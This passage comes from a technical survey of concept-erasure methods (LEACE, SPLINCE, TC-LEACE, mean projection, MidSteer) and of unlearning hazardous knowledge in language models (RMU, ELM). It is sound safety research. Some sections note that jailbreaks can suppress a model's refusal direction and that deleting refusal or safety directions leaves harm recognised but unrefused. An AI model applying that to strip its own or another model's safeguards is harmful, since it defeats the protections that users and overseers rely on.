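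r(x) = (0.5·x2, x2)

which leaves it at (0.1, 0.2). The distortion rises from LEACE's 0.36 to 0.45.

### The price depends on the angle

In whitened coordinates, LEACE is an orthogonal deletion. It removes the component of b that lies along a, and what remains of b has length sin θ. SPLINCE preserves b in full, but it has to pay for this somewhere else. The vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to a, in the plane of a and b, is

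(b − cos θ·a)/sin θ

SPLINCE sends a to zero and leaves b unchanged, so it sends this vector to b/sin θ. The vector's length grows from 1 to 1/sin θ, the largest stretch SPLINCE applies to any vector in whitened coordinates. The distortion grows faster, to 1/sin²θ times LEACE's.

| Angle between harmful and benign directions | Benign amplitude that LEACE keeps | Largest stretch under SPLINCE | SPLINCE distortion relative to LEACE |
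|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 30° | 0.50 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 10° | 0.17 | 5.8 | 33 |

A linear edit can separate two concepts whenever the angle between their directions isn't zero, but at 10 degrees the edit would hardly be small, because later layers would receive some activations several times larger than any in training.

Researchers can estimate the angle θ before editing a model by fitting one least-squares probe for the harmful concept and another for the benign label, then correlating their outputs. The correlation equals cos θ, up to its sign. A correlation of 0.5 means the angle is 60 degrees, and a linear edit can remove the harmful concept with little loss of the benign one. At 0.98, the angle is about 11 degrees and the loss is much larger.

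Protecting more abilities can make separation harder. With several benign labels, the relevant angle is between the harmful direction and the whole subspace B, and that angle can only shrink as B grows. Protecting a choice among 28 professions takes up to 27 directions, and a language model has many more abilities than that. If someone tried to protect enough of them, B would eventually contain the harmful direction and the theorem's condition would fail. SPLINCE can therefore protect only a short list of labelled abilities.

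### Why the edit's range matters when nobody retrains the model

SPLINCE preserves the benign signal's amplitude, but it doesn't recover any information that LEACE loses, because the two have the same kernel, as do LEACE and full-rank SAL. In the 30-degree case, SPLINCE doubles the noise along with the signal.

Holstege and colleagues prove in their second theorem that if two projections have the same kernel, linear classifiers retrained on their outputs without regularisation make the same predictions. Two activations that one projection maps to the same output are also mapped to the same output by the other, so an invertible linear map turns one projection's output into the other's. The classifier can absorb that map into its weights. Regularisation breaks the equivalence because it penalises large weights, which the classifier may need in order to use a signal that one of the projections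 has shrunk.

Other researchers' results fit the theorem. Pont and Garth compared several erasers by *worst-group accuracy*, a classifier's accuracy on the combination of task label and unwanted concept where it does worst. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background tends to match the type of bird, worst-group accuracy fell from 56.54% on the original activations to 13.71% after either LEACE or SPLINCE. On biographies, it fell from 78.77% to 59.47% after LEACE and 58.98% after SPLINCE. Protecting the task covariance made no useful difference on either dataset.

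A frozen language model is different, because its later layers can't adjust their weights to the edit. Suppose one of those layers computes x2 − x1 on the toy data. The covariance of that quantity with the benign label is 0.1 before the edit. After mean projection it is 0.2, after LEACE it is 0.04, and after SPLINCE it is still 0.1. The same holds for any fixed linear reader w, since

Cov(w·PX, Y) = w·P·Cov(X, Y) = w·Cov(X, Y)

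This is the main argument for SPLINCE in a language model, but the guarantee is limited. It covers the average relationship between each fixed linear reader and Y, while real layers are nonlinear and respond to individual activations.

Holstege and colleagues measured how much covariance with the task the older erasers keep on Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies used in earlier tests of erasure. With profession and gender correlated at 0.9, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared covariance with profession, and SAL kept 0.1%. SPLINCE keeps all of it by construction. In whitened coordinates, keeping 7% would correspond to an angle of about 15 degrees, and at that angle SPLINCE stretches some vectors by a factor of 3.8.

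They also tested Llama models on Winobias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two people identified by occupation, sometimes in line with gender stereotypes and sometimes against them. On 792 test prompts, SPLINCE did better than the other projections for two of the three models. Its results got worse when they applied it to more layers, possibly because each layer's edit adds its own stretching. This is some evidence that the choice of range helps in a frozen model, but it comes from one bias benchmark, and the advantage didn't appear in every model.

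### Correlated data and overlapping concepts

The angle between harmful and benign directions may be small because the model uses the same direction for both concepts, or because the two labels occur together in the data used to fit the eraser, which is a fact about the data rather than the model.

Consider a fitting set in which 90% of the harmful requests are about chemistry, compared with 10% of the harmless ones. To keep the two causes apart, suppose that the model stores harmfulness and chemistry in separate coordinates:

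| Request | Share of data | Harm coordinate | Chemistry coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, chemistry | 45% | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, chemistry | 5% | −3 | 1 |
| Harmful, other topic | 5% | 3 | −1 |
| Harmless, other topic | 45% | −1 | −1 |

The harm coordinate is positive for every harmful request and negative for every harmless one, so a probe could classify them all correctly from that coordinate alone. Probes often use other features too. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) studies probes that maximise the *margin*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. A probe that uses only the harm coordinate has a margin of 1. A probe that adds the harm and chemistry coordinates also classifies every request correctly, and its margin is √2, or about 1.41. Maximising the margin therefore selects the second probe, even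 though using the chemistry coordinate doesn't improve accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the benign features also separate the two classes among the examples nearest to the clean probe's boundary. It happens even if the correlation fails in the rest of the data, as it does in the two rare groups here.

INLP removes the directions its probe uses. In the chemistry example, its first step replaces the chemistry coordinate with half the difference between chemistry and harm. The result is 0 for both harmful chemistry requests and harmless requests on other topics, so a later layer can't use this coordinate to distinguish the topics in 90% of the data. In the other 10%, the coordinate now depends on harm as well as chemistry. Further steps can't undo this mixing, and enough of them can remove the whole representation.

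Their experiments began with classifiers that didn't use the unwanted concept at all, so a good eraser should have left them unchanged. One classifier predicted whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept to erase was the presence of negation words. INLP eventually reduced this classifier to random guessing at every correlation they tested between the two labels, except zero. Two classifiers for tweets fell below 60% accuracy.

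Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic test, the task was to detect number words and the concept to erase was sentence length. When the two labels agreed on 80% of examples, accuracy began to drop at iteration 27, which is when a cautious user might stop. By then, the erasure had made a previously clean classifier depend on sentence length, and changing the length moved its predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the edit.

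Kumar and colleagues conjecture that other probe-based methods will fail similarly. LEACE doesn't train a probe, so it avoids the margin problem, but correlations in the data still affect it. In the chemistry example, the mean activation is (1.2, 0.8) for harmful requests and (−1.2, −0.8) for harmless ones. The model represents the two concepts in separate coordinates, but the difference between these means points partly along the chemistry coordinate. After whitening, the angle between the harmful and benign directions is about 37 degrees, and LEACE preserves 60% of the chemistry signal's amplitude.

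Now give the four kinds of request equal shares and change nothing else. The class means become (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the angle becomes 90 degrees, and LEACE deletes harm without touching the chemistry signal. The activations for each kind of request haven't changed at all. (A maximum-margin probe would still choose the slanted boundary, because the nearest examples are where they were.)

Rebalancing can't help if the overlap is in the model. Suppose a single coordinate went up by 1 for harm and by 1 for chemistry, and no other coordinate carried either. Both covariances would lie along that coordinate in any balanced dataset, and no linear edit could erase one concept and protect the other. One way to check for this is to balance the fitting data so that the two labels are uncorrelated, then measure the angle between the covariances again. The overlap came from the data if the angle grows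 to nearly 90 degrees, and from the model if it stays small.

Kumar and colleagues recommend breaking the correlation more directly, with pairs of texts that differ only in the concept. For harmfulness, a pair might be a request for a dangerous synthesis and an equally technical request for a safe one. The result depends on whether the pairs cover every form the concept takes, which is hard to achieve for harmfulness.

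When two concepts overlap inside the model, Pont and Garth first train a transformation of the activations so that erasing one concept damages the other less, and then apply an eraser. This raised worst-group accuracy after LEACE from 13.71% to 74.45% on Waterbirds and from 59.47% to 81.61% on biographies. However, it is much easier to keep a classifier for one task working on transformed activations than to keep the later layers of a language model working on them.

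### Erasing harmfulness within each topic

Correlations in the data also make it harder to decide what erasure should remove. If most harmful requests in a dataset concern chemistry, for example, the topic alone is evidence of harm, and an eraser could be designed either to hide that evidence or to keep it.

Under linear guardedness, the answer is yes, because harmful and harmless examples must have equal means over the whole dataset. He, Li and colleagues (2026) call this *global* guardedness in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* and contrast it with a *conditional* version, which requires equal means within each value of Y. For the chemistry data, that means harmful and harmless examples have equal means among chemistry requests and equal means among all other requests.

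They prove that when Y and Z are associated, no edit can satisfy both versions and still leave Y linearly readable. The proof splits the covariance into a part within topics and a part between them. Let q be the share of chemistry requests. Let c1 and c0 be the covariances between activation and harm within chemistry and within other topics, ρ1 and ρ0 the shares of harmful requests, and μ1 and μ0 the mean activations. Then

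Cov(X, Z) = q·c1 + (1 − q)·c0 + q(1 − q)(ρ1 − ρ0)(μ1 − μ0)

Global guardedness makes the left side zero. If chemistry requests are more often harmful, and the edited activations still distinguish them from other requests, the last term isn't zero. The terms within topics must then cancel it, so harm stays linearly readable within at least one topic. This applies to SPLINCE, which preserves the difference between μ1 and μ0 by design. He et al. prove a matching conflict for full independence, so a stronger eraser with the same global target would have the same problem.

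Their alternative, *task-conditional LEACE* (TC-LEACE), applies LEACE to the covariances within topics. It deletes c1 and c0, at most two directions for yes/no labels, and leaves the difference between topics alone. Fitting it requires both labels for every example, but the finished edit is a single affine map that can be applied without labels.

The chemistry example shows what each method does to the chemistry coordinate.

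| Request | Before | After LEACE | After SPLINCE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, chemistry | 1 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Harmless, chemistry | 1 | 1.8 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful, other topic | −1 | −1.8 | −5 | −1 |
| Harmless, other topic | −1 | −0.2 | −0.56 | −1 |

After LEACE, the harmful and harmless averages are both exactly 0, as guaranteed. But anyone who knows that a request is about chemistry can still tell with certainty whether it is harmful by checking whether the coordinate is 0.2 or 1.8. The two largest groups have also moved close together, so a layer that uses this coordinate to detect chemistry gets a much weaker signal on 90% of the requests.

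SPLINCE restores the average gap between chemistry and other topics to its original size, mostly by moving the rare groups to 5 and −5. Harmful chemistry requests stay at 0.56. SPLINCE can therefore preserve the covariance exactly while greatly changing individual activations.

TC-LEACE leaves the coordinate at 1 for all chemistry requests and −1 for all others, and it deletes the harm coordinate's own contribution, so nothing distinguishes harmful from benign requests within a topic. Over the whole dataset, guessing that every chemistry request is harmful and every other request is benign would still be right 90% of the time.

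He and colleagues tested the idea on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, with associations almost as strong as in this example. The label to preserve was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

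| Probe, on activations from an X-ray model | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for pneumothorax | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Small neural probe for pneumothorax | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Linear probe for a tube, given the diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Best probe for a tube, given the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE cut the linear probe's loss by about three quarters, and it hid the tube from someone who knew the diagnosis about as well as LEACE did. Under LEACE, a collapsed lung also became harder to detect in patients with a tube than in patients without one, which matches the pattern in the chemistry table. When He and colleagues tried SPLINCE on the same images, retrained linear probes scored within 0.009 of their scores under LEACE.

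A routine check would have missed the remaining information about tubes, because LEACE guarantees that a linear probe for the tube scores exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit it. Detecting that information requires comparing patients with the same diagnosis. Similarly, someone who has erased harmfulness should test for it among chemistry requests alone, and separately among requests on other topics.

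The advantage of TC-LEACE depends on a strong association between the two concepts. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of facial attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with four image models. Most of the pairs were only weakly associated. For the most strongly associated third, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss that came from comparing faces across attribute groups. For the least associated third, it was very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can delete two directions where LEACE deletes one. They had predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce this loss over all pairs, but the prediction failed once they corrected for multiple tests.

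Conditional erasure also needs enough examples of the rare combinations. Only about 100 X-rays with a tube and no pneumothorax were available to fit each eraser in a 768-dimensional space. This was the group of diagnoses in which a linear probe recovered more of the erased concept after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. For harmful requests, the equivalent shortage would be of harmful requests outside chemistry and harmless ones within it, and without such examples no formula can separate harm from chemistry.

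When such examples are available, the conditional target seems better for safety work. The association that global guardedness is meant to hide is often an artifact of how researchers collected the prompts. Suppose 1% of requests to a deployed model are harmful, and the same proportions of harmful and benign requests are about chemistry as in the example. Then only about 8% of chemistry requests are harmful, so the topic is weak evidence of harm. Hiding that evidence would not justify making the model worse at chemistry.

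## What happens when harmful directions are removed from language models

An eraser deletes only the directions that someone has found, so its effect on a language model depends on how that model encodes harm. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) divided harmfulness into 55 categories, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, and looked for a direction for each. They then tried three ways of using those directions to make a model safer.

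### Fifty-five probes and nearly one direction

The study mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated most of the work on Qwen2-7B-Instruct. For each category, it compared 10 harmful prompts with 10 harmless ones from Alpaca. At every layer, it trained a linear probe on the output of the attention step, using all the tokens of each prompt. On Llama, the probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data.

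Ten prompts per class is a very small sample. If the researchers held out whole prompts, each test set had about two prompts. If they held out individual tokens, the probes' training data included other tokens from the same prompts.

To find out how many dimensions the 55 directions span, Shah and colleagues stacked the probes' weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values σ1, σ2 and so on, from largest to smallest. The *effective rank* is the smallest K for which

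(σ1² + … + σK²) / (σ1² + … + σ55²) ≥ 0.95

On Llama, K was 1 at every layer except the second-to-last. If the weight vectors all have the same length and every pair is equally far apart, the cosine between any two must be about 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees. The probes for employment scams and weapons therefore point in almost the same direction.

The shared direction may reflect the harmless prompts more than harm. The 55 probes seem to have used the same ten Alpaca prompts, so anything unusual about those ten would push every weight vector the same way. What remains after the shared direction doesn't look meaningful either, since clusters of the weight vectors matched the dataset's own broader groups of harms no better than chance.

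They also deleted each probe's weight vector from the activations and trained a new linear probe, which still averaged 87%. They suggest that each category may therefore have a nonlinear representation. But the new probes were also linear, so they must have used linear information that remained after the deletion. The experiment is effectively the first round of INLP, and the 87% result shows that the weight vector was the wrong direction to delete. Deleting the difference in means would have left a new linear probe no better than a constant guess on the fitting data.

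### Deleting the subspace, deleting one direction, and steering

The three interventions were these:

- **Subspace ablation** removes an activation's component along every one of the 55 directions.
- **Dominant-direction ablation** removes only the component along the first singular vector v.
- **Dominant-direction steering** subtracts a fixed multiple of v from every activation, then rescales the result to its original length.

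Shah and colleagues applied each of them at five layers and gave the model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for detecting harmful text, classified the responses as safe or unsafe. They measured utility by accuracy on MMLU.

| Intervention | Llama: safe responses | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: safe responses | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 of 100 | 55% | 92 of 100 | 61% |
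| Subspace ablation | 91 of 100 | 51% | 94 of 100 | 63% |
| Dominant-direction ablation | 91 of 100 | 60% | 92 of 100 | 62% |

Both kinds of ablation barely changed the rate of harmful output. With 100 prompts and a rate near 90%, the sampling error is about three points, so a two-point change is no evidence of an effect. The MMLU scores also look noisy, since there is no obvious reason for deleting a direction to raise Llama's score by five points.

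With steering at its best setting, all 100 of Llama's responses were safe and its MMLU accuracy fell only slightly. Steering greatly reduced Qwen's harmful responses but did not eliminate them. It also lowered the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated method for writing jailbreaks, from 94% to 50% on Llama, but the rate stayed at 100% on Qwen.

The one intervention that clearly worked is also the one that doesn't erase anything. Subtracting the same vector from every activation moves both class means by the same amount, so

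Cov(X − αv, Z) = Cov(X, Z)

and, before the rescaling, a new linear probe can separate harmful from harmless requests exactly as well as it could without steering. Steering moves the activations to a region where the model responds differently. That can be useful, but it is no evidence that removing a harmful concept makes a model safer.

Even the steering result depended on where in the model the researchers applied it. In the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, steering peaked at about 92 safe responses and gave no consistent improvement, while subspace ablation reached 94. Llama Guard flags only harmful content, so a garbled answer to a harmful request can count as safe. MMLU wouldn't detect this problem, because answering multiple-choice questions doesn't require fluent text.

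### What a harmfulness probe detects

All three interventions depend on the probes detecting harmfulness, but some of the probes' mistakes suggest that they respond to vocabulary instead. One probe gave a score of 0.92 out of 1 to the word "weapon" in a sentence about a chef's kitchen knives, and another gave 0.85 to "threat" in a weather report. Shah and colleagues also combined the 55 probes into a single detector and tested it on new datasets, using HarmBench for harmful requests and school mathematics problems for harmless ones. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 65%, even though mathematics problems should be easy to distinguish from harmful requests.

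The strongest evidence on this point comes from an untrained version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published versions from throughout its training. Maruyama and Pace examined 39 of these versions in an exploratory report. For each of seven categories of harm, they subtracted the mean activation of harmless Alpaca prompts from the mean activation of 1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. They scored the resulting directions by AUROC.

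At initialisation, when the weights were still random, the directions already scored about 0.9 or higher. A random network has not learned a concept of harm, but it maps different words to different activations, and the two datasets use different words.

To test this explanation, Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts with new vocabulary and the same meaning. At early checkpoints, scores for some categories dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum even at initialisation, so the rewriting can't have removed every cue. They then used test sets from earlier work in which each harmless prompt keeps the structure of a harmful prompt but replaces its harmful content. On these sets, the randomly initialised network scored near chance, and scores rose over training roughly as expected if the model were learning about harm. When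 the harmless prompts were also paraphrased, which made their sentence structure differ from that of the harmful ones, early scores were high again.

An earlier draft of the report includes two controls. In the first, Maruyama and Pace shuffled the labels 20 times. The average AUROC stayed at chance, 0.51, but single runs at later checkpoints could score high or low by accident, because even meaningless labels can line up with some of the structure in a model's activations once they are highly structured. One high score is therefore weak evidence that a direction has captured harm. In the second control, a direction for true against false statements started much lower and rose gradually, so the problem isn't common to all concepts and probably lies in the harmfulness datasets.

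Trained models may still represent harm, since by the end of training the directions also scored well on reworded prompts. But an eraser can't separate harm from the other differences between two datasets. LEACE fitted on BeaverTails and Alpaca would remove a style of question along with any representation of harm, and harmful requests in another style might remain detectable.

The Olmo results also conflict with the finding that harm is nearly one-dimensional. The seven directions were related throughout training but never merged. Violence, financial crime, non-violent crime and drugs formed a fairly tight group, privacy stayed well apart, and hate speech and discrimination were in between. The Olmo experiments used 100 times as many prompts per category as the 55 probes did, so they provide better evidence. Still, some of this pattern also appeared in the random network, so shared wording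 must account for part of it.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao and colleagues found that chat models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, although people often treat the two directions as the same because models usually refuse requests they recognise as harmful. The researchers read harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, and refusal at the last token of the fixed text that the chat format adds after it. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' judgement of whether the request was harmful. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

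Maruyama and Pace saw a related asymmetry when they steered the final Olmo model, which refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. Pushing activations towards harmfulness raised the refusal rate to very high levels, in some cases nearly 100%, while pushing them away lowered it only modestly. Harmfulness therefore seems to be one of several inputs to refusal.

This makes the steering result on Llama harder to interpret. If subtracting v moved activations away from harmfulness, we would expect slightly fewer refusals based on the Olmo results, but the responses became safer. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so we can't tell from the formula alone which way the steering pushed activations. If it pushed them towards harmfulness, the model may have refused more requests of every kind. The refusal rate on harmless requests would help show whether this happened,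 but Shah and colleagues report only MMLU for benign use.

Deleting the harmfulness direction targets a model's ability to recognise harm, which it needs in order to refuse selectively. If the refusal direction is deleted instead, the model can still recognise harm but no longer refuses in response. The same linear algebra applies to directions that support safe behaviour, so anyone who can edit a model's activations can delete those too.

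### When deleting a direction is the best linear edit

Most researchers who delete a direction from a language model use mean projection, not LEACE. If s is the difference between the class means, scaled to length 1, the edit is

f(h) = h − (s·h)s

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that projecting out s is exactly LEACE if the activations have mean zero and identity covariance. Under those conditions, the whitening matrix W in the LEACE formula is the identity and the offset is zero, so the formula reduces to projecting out Cov(X, Z), which points along s for a yes/no label.

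Real activations satisfy neither condition. Mean projection still removes the concept linearly, but it loses LEACE's guarantee of making the smallest possible edit.

**Without centring**, the edit removes the average activation's component along s as well as the part that varies with the concept. In the earlier toy data, LEACE had a distortion of 0.36 and orthogonal deletion had a distortion of 1. If x1 averages 5 instead of 0, LEACE's distortion is still 0.36, because it subtracts the mean before editing and adds it back afterwards. Orthogonal deletion sets x1 to zero for every example, which raises its distortion to 1 + 5² = 26. Of that 26, 25 comes from removing a shift that harmful and harmless requests share.

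Plain deletion, which doesn't use whitening, sets the removed coordinate to zero, whereas LEACE replaces it with the best estimate from the rest of the activation. With plain deletion, later layers that use the coordinate therefore get an input less like those they were trained on.

A worse failure occurs when the deleted direction s isn't the difference in means. Shah and colleagues deleted the directions given by probe weights, which point along the difference in means only after whitening. On unwhitened activations, deleting these directions guarantees neither that the concept is removed nor that the edit is small.

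### The exact edit changed very little

Gaintseva and colleagues tested how much whitening helps in practice by trying to stop language models from writing about horses. They edited every self-attention layer and gave the models 80 prompt templates, including requests for short stories, poems and definitions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored each output from 0 to 10 for how much it concerned horses. They ran the same templates on motorcycles, cows, pigs, dogs and legislators, which the edits were meant to preserve.

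They also varied the strength β of the edit. β multiplies the part of each activation that LEACE subtracts, so β = 1 is LEACE itself. Each cell below gives the score for horses, then the average score for the other five concepts.

| Model | No edit | LEACE, β = 1 | LEACE, β = 2 | LEACE, β = 3 | Plain deletion, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.6 / 8.5 | 8.5 / 8.4 | 5.0 / 7.8 | 0.2 / 4.0 | 1.5 / 2.5 |
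| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.7 / 8.5 | 8.5 / 8.5 | 6.9 / 8.5 | 0.6 / 8.4 | 3.6 / 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.7 / 8.5 | 8.7 / 8.5 | 8.0 / 8.4 | 3.0 / 8.4 | 8.5 / 8.5 |

Whitening helps remove a concept while preserving others. On Qwen2.5 7B, LEACE, which uses whitening, nearly eliminated the horse concept at β = 3 and left the other concepts intact, while plain deletion removed less of the horse concept and reduced the others by about half. On the 14B model, plain deletion had almost no effect until β = 4, when the horse concept fell to 2.9 and the other concepts to 4.6.

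But at β = 1, the only strength at which the edit is an eraser, all three models kept writing about horses. One reason may be that the edit covers only the attention outputs, so the embedding of "horse" in the prompt and the feed-forward layers can still carry the concept. The researchers also computed the activations' covariance matrix once per model, which suggests that they fitted the erasers on unedited activations rather than layer by layer as concept scrubbing does.

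The stronger edits are no longer erasure. Multiplying the subtracted part by β changes the covariance with the label to

Cov(f(X), Z) = (1 − β)·Cov(X, Z)

On the fitting data, the gap between the class means is zero at β = 1. At β = 2 it is as large as in the original model but reversed, and at β = 3 it is reversed and twice as large, so a new linear probe could use it to tell the classes apart. The models stopped writing about horses because the edit pushed horse prompts far to the non-horse side. As in the experiments with 55 kinds of harm, the behaviour barely changed until the edit went beyond removing the concept.

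*MidSteer*'s main proposal is to use this kind of push deliberately, by turning one concept into another. In whitened coordinates, let a be the covariance of the activations with the source concept and c their covariance with the target concept. The edit is

u → u + (c − a)(a·u)/(a·a)

The map sends a to c and leaves every vector perpendicular to a unchanged. Setting c = 0 gives LEACE. Setting c = −a gives a reflection, which the paper calls LEACE-Switch. This reflection also turns the target concept back into the source.

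Gaintseva and colleagues tested their method with toxicity as the source concept and helpfulness as the target. The model continued fairly toxic text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and a classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the method lowered toxicity from 0.371 to 0.281 at strength β = 5, without lowering scores for unrelated concepts such as politeness and mathematics. LEACE-Switch reached 0.346 at the same strength. Ordinary steering left toxicity at 0.380 and cut the average score for unrelated concepts from 8.5 to 3.1.

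These results are weaker than they look. At β = 1, where *MidSteer* performs the switch it was derived for, toxicity on Llama rose slightly, to 0.388. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which started at 0.265, *MidSteer* reached 0.256 at β = 5 and LEACE-Switch did slightly better, with 0.244. The scores also fluctuate as β increases, by as much as the methods differ. Helpfulness didn't improve on either model. The paper's MMLU results measure how similar the edited model's text is to the original model's, not whether its answers are still correct.

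### Why one direction fits hazardous knowledge poorly

Hazardous knowledge lacks the natural labels that toxicity and harmful requests have, because it consists of many separate facts. Labelling texts as "dangerous biology" or "other" captures only the topic that the dangerous texts share, which is a small part of what each one contains.

A simple model shows how little of each fact is removed when one direction is deleted. Suppose the dangerous texts contain n equally common facts, and each fact adds its own vector of length 1 to the activation. The vectors are perpendicular to one another, and the harmless texts have a mean of zero. The mean of the dangerous texts is then the average of the n vectors, which has length 1/√n. LEACE or mean projection makes the two class means equal by deleting a single direction, so a linear probe can no longer detect the topic. But each fact's vector has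 a component of only 1/√n along that direction, so plain mean projection removes only 1/n of the vector's squared length. With 100 facts, each vector keeps 99% of its squared length.

Deleting all 100 facts would take 100 directions and 100 sets of labels. Many of those directions would also be needed for ordinary biology, because facts about how a virus enters a cell, for example, are used in both vaccine and weapons research. A model stores facts in its weights, and they appear in the activations only when a prompt elicits them, so anyone collecting activations would first need prompts that elicit every fact.

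### Removing knowledge from the weights

For these reasons, most work on removing hazardous knowledge retrains the model's weights. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) compares three retraining methods.

- **RMU** (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the model so that its activations on dangerous texts line up with a random vector.
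- **RepNoise** also disrupts the activations on harmful texts, by training them towards random noise while making the model worse at predicting the texts.
- **ELM** (erasure of language memory), their own method, trains the model to continue a dangerous text as someone ignorant of the subject would.

ELM gets its training target from the original model. It runs the model on the same text twice more, once with a prefix that attributes the text to an expert and once with a prefix that attributes it to a novice. The target probability of each next token x is proportional to

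P(x) · [P(x | novice) / P(x | expert)]^η

If a token has probability 0.4 under the expert prefix and 0.1 under the novice prefix, then with η = 1 ELM divides its weight by four. A token equally likely under both prefixes keeps its weight. ELM then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and trains small low-rank additions to the early layers to match the resulting probabilities. A second loss term keeps the model's predictions on other text as they were. For smaller models, a third term keeps the writing fluent.

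The WMDP columns below give accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions. Guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| | RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% |
| | RepNoise | 29.7% | 37.7% | 53.3% |
| | ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% |
| | RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% |
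| | RepNoise | 59.9% | 44.1% | 60.1% |
| | ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 82.7% | 61.8% | 80.8% |
| | ELM | 33.1% | 27.1% | 78.4% |

Unlike the linear deletions, ELM greatly reduced the knowledge it targeted, and it lowered MMLU scores by about two points. It also worked on a 32-billion-parameter model, which had much more of that knowledge to remove. RMU matched ELM on Zephyr but did much worse on Llama. Tuning may explain part of that gap, since Gandikota and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves. In a separate test on knowledge of the Harry Potter books, they say RMU might need a more thorough search over its settings before anyone can judge its limits.

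ELM's biology scores of 32% and 33% are still well above guessing, since the sampling error on 1,273 questions is a little over one point. Either some knowledge survived, or a model can answer some questions by ruling out implausible options.

Both ELM and RMU lowered accuracy on the MMLU subjects closest to the erased ones, which the average MMLU score doesn't show. ELM lowered it less, but the paper still lists this as a limitation. ELM preserves other knowledge almost entirely through its loss term for other text. Without that term, Zephyr's biology accuracy fell to 24.3%, but its MMLU accuracy also fell to 23.6%, about the level of random guessing, so the model had lost its general knowledge too.

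Gandikota and colleagues also claim that ELM writes more fluently about erased subjects than its competitors. They measured fluency by how predictable the text was to a different model, with lower scores being better. ELM did better than RMU on Zephyr (10.9 against 24.8) but worse on Llama 3 8B Instruct (7.4 against 3.0), so the claim doesn't hold in general.

After the training, the researchers fitted linear probes to predict the correct answers to the WMDP questions from Zephyr's activations. The probes did little better than guessing at every layer for both ELM and RMU, but could still recover some cybersecurity knowledge after RepNoise. This is much better evidence of removal than a low test score alone, although it covers only what linear probes can find. On dangerous texts, RMU made activation sizes abnormal at every layer, while ELM made them abnormal in the early layers but normal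 again from the middle of the network onwards. The researchers suggest that the disturbance in RMU's late layers harms its fluency.

ELM also resisted a 5,000-step automated search for adversarial prompts that succeeded on the original model. However, further training can restore removed knowledge, so passing these tests right after unlearning doesn't show that the removal is permanent.

### Editing individual features

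In ELM, RMU and RepNoise, training determines which weights change. PISCES, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues introduced in 2025, selects them explicitly. It breaks the vectors stored in a model's feed-forward layers into simpler features, identifies those that belong to the target concept, and removes them from the weights. In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, Gur-Arieh and colleagues reported that PISCES removed concepts slightly better than leading methods and did much less damage to other knowledge.

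Breaking vectors into features matters because single neurons, the coordinates of an activation, tend to be active for several concepts. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) listed the 80 most active neurons in Gemma 2 2B for each of four parts of speech, and about 38% of the neurons appeared on all four lists. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, reduced the overlap to about 18%.

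One experiment compared two methods of removing a single concept while preserving the rest. The first set the relevant neurons or autoencoder features to zero. The second shrank each value in proportion to the probability that it came from the target concept, so a value typical of several concepts shrank less than one typical of the target alone. With shrinking, autoencoder features separated the target from other concepts better than neurons did in 38 of 40 comparisons. With zeroing, they did so in only 19 of 40, about what chance would produce. The experiment used ordinary concepts such as news topics and emotions, but hazardous knowledge overlaps with benign knowledge at least as much, so editing autoencoder features instead of neurons probably won't help if the edit sets them to zero.

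### Deleting a concept only during training

*Concept ablation fine-tuning* (Casademunt et al., 2025) projects unwanted directions out of a model's activations during fine-tuning and stops when training ends. Unlike the edits described so far, it doesn't require the final model to work without the deleted information.

The purpose is to control what the model learns. If P is the projection and L the training loss, the gradient that reaches the activation x is

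∂L/∂x = Pᵀ · ∂L/∂(Px)

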